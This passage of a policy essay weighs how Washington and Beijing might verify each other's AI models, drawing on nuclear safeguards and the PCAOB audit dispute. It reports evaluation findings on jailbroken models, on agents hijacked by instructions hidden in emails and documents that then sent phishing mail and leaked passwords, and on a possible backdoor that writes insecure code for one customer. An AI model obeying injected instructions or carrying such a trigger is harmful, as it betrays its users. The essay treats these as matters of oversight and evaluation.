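Domestic access plays a more direct role in nuclear inspections. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, states without nuclear weapons accept International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspections of all their peaceful nuclear material. *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (INFCIRC/153), an IAEA document, sets out this obligation, and its paragraph 7 requires each state to establish and maintain its own system of accounting for the material. The IAEA then verifies the system's findings, partly by taking its own measurements.

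The basic calculation is

opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock = material unaccounted for

Suppose a plant starts the year with 100 kilograms of uranium, receives 40 and ships 35. It should have 105 left. If it finds only 103, two kilograms are unaccounted for. They may be stuck in the pipes, or a measurement may be wrong, but inspectors can check the records, weigh some of the material themselves and ask for an explanation.

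According to an IAEA article, a national organisation was meant to lay the foundations for international inspection as far as possible. This resembles Trager and colleagues' proposal to certify national AI regulators, except that nuclear inspectors check both the regulator and the material. The nuclear case supports the idea that good domestic oversight makes a better international offer. But the agreement requires states to establish such a system, so a state could sign before it had one. As with chemical plants, the government could then gain domestic access in order to keep its promise.

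Nuclear accounting works because any plutonium that is removed will be missing from the stock. Copying Heron leaves the original in place, so a count of models would show nothing missing. The closest equivalent is to account for the hours AI chips spend working. A data centre declares what its chips did, and inspectors repeat some of the work and look for unexplained hours. This could reveal a hidden training run, though probably not a copied file. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that chips are also harder to track than nuclear material, which is radioactive and detectable at borders.

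IAEA inspectors long concentrated on what states declared, and Iraq ran a secret nuclear weapons programme while it had a full safeguards agreement. After the programme was discovered, the IAEA approved an additional protocol in 1997 to give inspectors more power to look for undeclared activities. If Washington and Beijing showed each other only the models they chose to declare, their arrangement would have the same weakness that Iraq exploited.

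The United States and China are exempt from the standard agreement because the treaty recognises both as nuclear powers, but both voluntarily offered to open civilian sites to inspection. The United States announced its offer in 1967, partly to answer complaints that inspections would put other countries' nuclear industries at a disadvantage. Its agreement took effect in 1980 and China's in 1989. Each government lists the eligible civilian sites, and the IAEA chooses which to inspect. Both countries later added a version of the additional protocol. The IAEA (2016) reports separately on states with these voluntary agreements.

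Both governments had access to their own military sites but left them off the lists. Control at home limited what each could offer, but both offered far less than that limit, so it would have been a poor guide to their actual offers.

They could make a similar arrangement for AI. Each would list, for example, every public chatbot above a certain size, and the other's examiners would choose two a year for supervised questioning at short notice. A host that wanted to deceive them would have to keep a convincing weaker double of every model on the list, which is harder than preparing one. The arrangement would still leave out military systems and models that companies keep for their own use. Heron would qualify only once it was public, three months after the company's staff began to use it.

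## What each government could credibly demand

Instead of waiting for an offer, either government could ask to examine the other's models. Suppose Washington asks to test Heron in Hangzhou, with its safeguards removed, before the public launch. Beijing would probably ask whether the San Francisco company has to go through the same test. The company doesn't have to, though it may have agreed to. If a state can fairly demand only what it imposes at home, as the argument's third premise implies, the lack of a requirement would weaken Washington's request, by an amount that depends on why domestic rules should matter.

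### Why the rules at home might matter

The most familiar reason is *consistency*. If a government asks foreign companies to bear a burden that it spares its own, foreigners will suspect it of seeking a commercial advantage. Trade law gives this complaint some weight. A World Trade Organization member that has opened a service sector to foreigners must generally treat them no worse than its own companies, with an exception for essential security. Consistency concerns only how a government treats companies, so a government can be consistent without admitting any foreign examiners.

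*Reciprocity* concerns foreign examiners. A government that asks to test a rival's models should accept the same tests of its own. It could promise this even if it did no testing at home, much as the United States agreed to chemical inspections before it had a law providing for them.

The rules at home are also evidence of *workability*. If companies have gone through a test for years and still release good models on time, a rival's developers cannot easily argue that it would ruin them. The evidence can also come from a test run by another country, such as a British test of an American model, or from a voluntary test, which shows the burden on companies as clearly as a compulsory one. But it applies only to the test that the companies took, so a developer whose model has faced an afternoon of questions about history has not shown that it could cope with a month of attempts to extract attack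 code.

### Applying the reasons to each government

Beijing might ask Washington to make assessment compulsory for American models, and it would have a good case for compulsion because China already requires assessment of public chatbots. But China can consistently demand only what it imposes itself, which is mainly a content check shortly before public launch, and Washington has no use for a test of what Heron writes about the Party's history. If Beijing asked for a compulsory hacking test instead, Washington could reply that China has none. The industry ministry's new safety benchmark might eventually weaken that reply, depending on what it covers.

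China has good evidence that a compulsory check before launch is workable. Hundreds of services have gone through the filing while Chinese developers nearly caught up with American ones, so such a check evidently doesn't destroy an AI industry. But this check puts little burden on developers, so its record is weak evidence of how much a deeper one would. Beijing could reciprocate by offering American officials test accounts like those the CAC receives. The main obstacle would be in Washington, because Executive Order 14409 expressly creates no authority for compulsory permits, so Beijing would in effect be asking for an act of Congress.

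Washington's most useful demand would be to test Chinese models for hazards without their safeguards, as leading American developers often let the US institute do with theirs. Beijing could answer that the American tests are voluntary and that Chinese companies are just as free to volunteer. As an objection to unequal burdens, this is somewhat weak, because a Chinese developer is hardly worse off taking a test if nearly every leading American developer takes it too. The objection still has some force, since an American company can withdraw when the test becomes uncomfortable and a Chinese company bound by a treaty could not.

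Washington could avoid the problem by asking Beijing only to let Chinese developers sign voluntary agreements with the US institute, which is all that American law provides for at home. Few would dispute that the tests are workable, because DeepSeek already runs such tests itself on models whose weights it plans to publish. Reciprocating would be much harder, because Washington would have to let Chinese officials try a version of Heron without safeguards, and in September it was reluctant to let even British officials see new models.

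It also matters who asks. *The Uninvited Inspectors* (王, 2026), a commentary on the website China Economic Net, describes a July 2026 visit to Beijing, Shanghai and Hangzhou by a delegation from the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress. The delegation could not get meetings with some leading Chinese technology companies. The year before, the commission had urged the American government to tighten export controls. A company is unlikely to admit people who may use what they learn to recommend sanctions against it, even if the request seems fair.

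### Twenty years of asking for audit papers

The closest precedent between the two countries is the inspection of auditors. A Chinese company listed in New York must publish audited accounts, and its auditor is often a firm in mainland China or Hong Kong. American law requires the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to inspect that firm. The inspectors choose some of the firm's audits, read the working papers and question the staff.

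Congress created the PCAOB in 2002, after accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, and explicitly extended its powers to foreign audit firms. The law's drafters thought that exempting foreign auditors would leave "a significant loophole in the protection offered U.S. investors", according to *Financial Statement Auditors*, a 2025 speech by PCAOB board member George Botic. The demand that foreign auditors accept inspection was consistent, because American auditors faced the same inspections, and workable, since the board inspects firms in more than 50 jurisdictions.

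China refused anyway. According to the law firm DLA Piper (2022), Chinese authorities frustrated inspections by invoking laws on state secrets. They also treated the inspections as a matter of sovereignty. China's revised Securities Law, in force since March 2020, bars foreign securities regulators from investigating or collecting evidence directly in mainland China, and bars anyone from sending them documents without official approval. The worry about secrets had some basis, because the audit papers of a state oil company may contain details of its reserves and contracts. Coe and Vaynman describe the same problem in arms control, where inspectors learn more than they were sent to find out.

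By 2021 the refusal affected a large part of the market. In the 13 months to September of that year, 15 firms in mainland China and Hong Kong signed audit reports for 191 public companies worth about $1.9 trillion in total, according to the PCAOB.

In December 2020, Congress passed the Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act. If Chinese authorities obstructed inspections for three years in a row, companies that used the affected auditors would lose the right to trade on American markets. On 26 August 2022 the PCAOB signed a protocol with the China Securities Regulatory Commission and the finance ministry. PCAOB (2022) gives the three conditions that the board had set for complete access:

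- It alone would choose the firms, audits and possible violations to examine, without consulting the Chinese authorities.
- Its inspectors would see complete working papers, with nothing blacked out, and could keep what they needed.
- It could interview and take testimony from anyone involved in the audits.

The board then tested the promise on the cases where China had most reason to break it. More than 30 of its staff spent nine weeks in Hong Kong inspecting eight audits by KPMG Huazhen and PricewaterhouseCoopers Hong Kong. They deliberately included large state-owned enterprises and companies in sensitive industries, whose papers China had previously withheld. They added one audit after a firm disclosed new information on the first day of fieldwork. They asked for documents in two batches to see whether the authorities would meet both deadlines, and the authorities did. In December the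 board withdrew its finding that China was obstructing it.

The first inspections found serious deficiencies in all four of the KPMG Huazhen audits reviewed and in three of the four at PricewaterhouseCoopers Hong Kong, according to Thomson Reuters' *U.S. Inspections Show Unacceptable Rates of Problems in Chinese and Hong Kong*. A deficiency of this kind means that the auditor had too little evidence for its opinion, not that the company's accounts were false. But the inspectors reviewed only four audits at each firm and picked them partly because they looked risky. The PCAOB's preliminary view was that the problems resembled those it finds on first visits to other countries. In November 2023 it fined three Chinese firms and four individuals a total of $7.9 million, according to its *All International Updates*.

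### Was it the rule or the threat?

The domestic rule applied to American auditors for 18 years, but China did not open its files. Twenty months after Congress added the threat of delisting, China signed the protocol. The board credits the leverage Congress gave it. The board has some reason to flatter Congress, but the timing supports its account. Chinese regulators began arranging to hand over documents for investigations in April 2022, a few months after the board formally found that China was obstructing it.

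The threat was probably not the only cause. Chinese technology shares had fallen heavily by the spring of 2022, which gave Beijing another reason to reassure foreign investors. One case is not enough to determine how much each factor contributed. But eighteen years of consistency had failed, and it seems very unlikely that another year of it would have succeeded on its own.

The domestic rule still mattered, because it made the threat easier to defend. Washington could present delisting as the penalty for failing a condition that everyone else met, and Beijing could accept the condition without being singled out. The rule also defined "complete" access as the same papers inspectors would have requested in the United States, which left less room to negotiate for a summary or a selection instead. An American government with no inspections at home could also have threatened delisting, but it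 would have had to invent both the demand and the justification.

Reciprocity played little part, because hardly any American companies list their shares in mainland China and Beijing had almost no equivalent inspections to ask for. China gave way on a nearly one-sided demand, which suggests that a state can get more than reciprocity would justify if refusing would harm the other side enough.

The board has kept its access, though there have been problems. Two weeks before the protocol, five large state-owned companies, including PetroChina and China Life, announced they would leave the New York Stock Exchange. The board could still inspect their past audits but not future ones. Botic said in September 2025 that about 70 companies from mainland China had gone public in the United States that year, most of them with auditors outside China. The board planned to examine this closely. In February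 2026 the head of the Securities and Exchange Commission told senators that new board members would look into suspicions that China was gaming the agreement (Roland, 2026, *US SEC's Atkins says PCAOB members to review China compliance*).

In October 2026 the board's chairman, Demetrios Logothetis, made the first visit to mainland China by a head of the PCAOB. He watched inspections in Shanghai and met the securities regulator's chairman in Beijing, according to China Economic Review's *US top auditor visits China for inspections* (2026). China had once objected to a foreign regulator's presence on the mainland. Caixin's *PCAOB在上海进行审计检查 主席现场观摩* (2026) (roughly, "PCAOB inspects audits in Shanghai as its chairman looks on") describes continued full access as the key to cooperation. Linklaters' *China provides complete access to PCAOB to inspect audit firms* explains that the board can still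 make a new finding of obstruction at any time, which would restart the countdown to a trading ban. Congress cut that countdown from three years to two in December 2022.

### What could take the place of delisting

The table compares the audit demand with the demands that each government might make about AI.

| Demand | Matches the rules at home? | Would the asking government accept the same? | Has it worked anywhere? | Cost of refusing |
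|---|---|---|---|---|
| American inspection of Chinese auditors | Yes | The question hardly arose | Yes, in more than 50 jurisdictions | None until 2020, then delisting |
| Chinese demand for compulsory content checks | Yes | Probably | Yes, on hundreds of Chinese services | No specific penalty |
| Chinese demand for compulsory hacking tests | No | Unclear | Only as voluntary tests | No specific penalty |
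| American demand for hacking tests without safeguards | Partly, since American developers volunteer | Doubtful | Yes, at the American and British institutes | No specific penalty |

A threat works when the expected loss from refusing is greater than the cost of giving in. If *p* is the chance that the other side carries out the threat, *L* is the resulting loss and *C* is the cost of compliance, the condition is

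*p* × *L* > *C*

Suppose Beijing valued the secrecy of its unreleased models at $10 billion and saw a one-in-four chance that Washington would carry out its threat. Beijing would then comply only if the threatened loss exceeded $40 billion. In the audit dispute, the loss could have been very large, and the papers mostly described the past business of ordinary companies. With AI, Beijing would give up much more by complying, because examiners would learn about a model's current weaknesses.

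The nearest equivalent to delisting would be shutting Chinese models out of the American market. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that American businesses already use Chinese open-weight models widely, but that much of this use is hard to track. A ban would therefore be hard to enforce. It would also cost Chinese developers little at first, because they earn nothing directly from free American downloads of their weights. The committee thinks these developers have begun to make money from their popularity, so the threat may grow stronger as they sell more paid services.

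Carrying out the threat would also hurt American companies, which makes it less believable. The same investigation found that the United States has no competitive open-weight alternative at the price and performance customers want. Williams (2026) likewise warns in *China's Open-Weight Challenge to U.S. AI Leadership* that the United States is betting on frontier models that could be losing ground to cheaper open ones. Delisting would have hurt American shareholders too, but they could have sold their shares or exchanged them for shares listed in Hong Kong.

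Advanced chips would be a stronger incentive, since Chinese developers want them and American companies design the best ones. But the September talks did not include chip export controls. Trading chips for access might also be a bad deal for Washington, because the chips would help Chinese developers build the generation of models after the one it had learned about.

Beijing has even fewer threats suited to the demand. The leading American developers do not offer their chatbots in mainland China, so they have no sales there to lose. China's limits on exports of rare earths, which manufacturers need for magnets and electronics, helped bring about a trade truce in 2025. But those limits put pressure on whole industries, and Washington would have reason to doubt that Beijing would reopen such a dispute for a week's access to Heron.

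### Assessment as the price of entry

A state can also make its demand a condition of doing business, as China already does. The Interim Measures cover any company that offers generative AI to the public in mainland China, wherever it is based, and Article 20 lets the CAC have other agencies take technical measures against foreign services that break the rules. An American developer that wanted Chinese customers would have to open a test account for the provincial office, as a company from Hangzhou does. This demand is consistent with what China requires of its own companies, needs no treaty and doesn't oblige Beijing to let anyone examine Chinese models in return.

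A condition of entry applies only to companies that want to enter the market, so it currently produces almost no information about the strongest American models, whose developers stay out.

The United States could set its own condition by requiring tests of Chinese models. *Test, Standardize, Restrict* (Remler, 2026) argues that neither banning advanced Chinese models nor ignoring their risks would serve American interests. Washington could be accused of inconsistency if it tested only Chinese models, since American models face no compulsory tests, and it would have to justify the difference on national security grounds. Requiring tests for everyone would give it a stronger case for testing Chinese companies' models, but American developers would lose the freedom that the White House has promised them.

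Enforcement would be harder than in China. In the foreword to the House report, the committee chairmen compare Chinese models to equipment from the telecoms companies Huawei and ZTE. A congressional committee warned about that equipment in 2012, but carriers, mostly small and rural ones, kept buying it because it was cheap and worked. Removing it later cost billions of dollars. The House Select Committee on China announced the report's findings under a title that expresses the same worry, *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models* (2026).

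The comparison with Huawei is more useful as a warning about dependence than as a guide to inspection. Huawei had to sell and ship its equipment, so a regulator could stop shipments at a port. An American company can download a Chinese model and run it on its own computers without signing a contract with the developer, so the US government would have to make American users report what they run. The House report has a group of recommendations under the heading "Know What Is Running".

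Even a well-enforced condition covers only the product on sale. The Hangzhou company could submit a weaker version of Heron for the American market and keep the full version at home, much as the state-owned companies delisted from New York before the inspectors arrived.

### Testing published models without asking

American officials can test models with published weights without demanding access. The White House's AI Action Plan directs the US institute to evaluate frontier models from China and publish the results. In September 2025 the institute, then called CAISI, compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. The largest gaps were in hacking and software engineering, where the best American model solved over 20 percent more tasks than the best DeepSeek model.

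When testers used a common trick to get around safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 percent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models. Agents built on that model were 12 times as likely as agents built on the American models to follow malicious instructions that led them away from the user's task. In a simulation, hijacked agents sent phishing emails and passed on users' passwords.

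Two months later the institute tested Kimi K2 Thinking, then the most capable Chinese model, and found it only modestly better than DeepSeek V3.1 and still behind the leading American models at hacking and software engineering (CAISI, 2025). Its answers agreed with about 26 percent of the Communist Party talking points in the test when it was questioned in Chinese, but only 7 percent in English. The American test may have picked up the effects of Moonshot preparing the model for the Chinese government's own test, since Chinese officials care most about what Chinese users read. A difference in the training data could also explain the gap.

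The evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 shows how good this kind of access can be. The institute ran the model on cloud servers with Nvidia chips, so DeepSeek could neither see the questions nor swap the model. The institute also repeated one of DeepSeek's published results to check its setup, and chose its benchmarks in advance so that nobody could pick them to suit the outcome. CAISI (2026) concluded that V4 was about eight months behind the American frontier, whereas DeepSeek's own figures implied about two months.

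Part of the difference came from tests that DeepSeek could not have prepared for. On unpublished tasks that required rewriting programs in another programming language, V4 scored 44 percent and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 78 percent. The institute rated GPT-5.5 at 1,260 points and V4 at 800 on its overall scale, where every 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. If V4 had an even chance of solving a task, GPT-5.5 would solve it more than nine times in ten. V4's hacking score was less certain because the institute estimated it from only some of the tasks.

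The test of Kimi K3 three months later was much more limited, mainly because Moonshot had not yet published the weights. It released the model on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) came out on 23 July. The way Moonshot hosted the model restricted which tests the two institutes could run, so they estimated its overall hacking skill from a single benchmark of 41 tasks.

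Kimi K3 did not run code of its own choosing on the target, the most serious kind of break-in, in any of the 41 cases, while the best American models did so in 20 on average. K3's true success rate could still be as high as about 7 percent. In a simulated attack on a company's network, K3 completed all 32 steps in one of ten attempts, compared with six and seven out of ten for the best American models. One success in ten is consistent with a true rate anywhere from under 1 percent to about 45 percent. The simulation had no defenders, so even reliable success would not prove that a model could break into a well-guarded company.

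This method works even when a developer has published no results of its own. Z.ai had not reported how easily attackers could hijack agents built on its GLM-5.2 model, so CAISI tested this by hiding 31 known attacks in emails, calendar events and documents. According to CAISI (2026), it finished its assessment on 8 July, about three weeks after Z.ai released the weights on 16 June, and anyone who wanted the model could already have downloaded it by then.

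White-box access also doesn't guarantee that examiners will find everything. The House Homeland Security Committee found that the behaviour and security of Chinese models can differ in ways that ordinary evaluations may miss. For example, a model might write insecure code only when a request mentions a particular customer. A tester who never mentioned that customer would see nothing wrong.

The way Washington publicises the results may make its other demands harder for Beijing to accept. When the first DeepSeek evaluation came out, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said it was clear that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind". In June the administration reportedly told the institute to stop publishing reports on what leading models can do, but in July the institute published its assessments of GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3. If the halt applies only to American models, Beijing can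 fairly complain that Washington publicises the faults of Chinese models but not those of American ones. A Chinese developer that gave the institute's testers access would have to expect the same treatment.

China can use this method much less. It can download OpenAI's open-weight model, gpt-oss, but not the leading closed models.

A model can be downloaded only after its weights are published, and a condition of market entry takes effect only when a company wants to sell something. The Hangzhou company's staff use Heron for more than three months before either happens. Once Heron opens to the public on 22 June, American testers could question the chatbot but still could not examine its weights. They would have no access at all to the full version of MiniMax's M4, or to any especially capable model that DeepSeek's ethics committee refused to publish. American examiners may therefore lose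 access to Chinese models just when the developers begin to think them dangerous.
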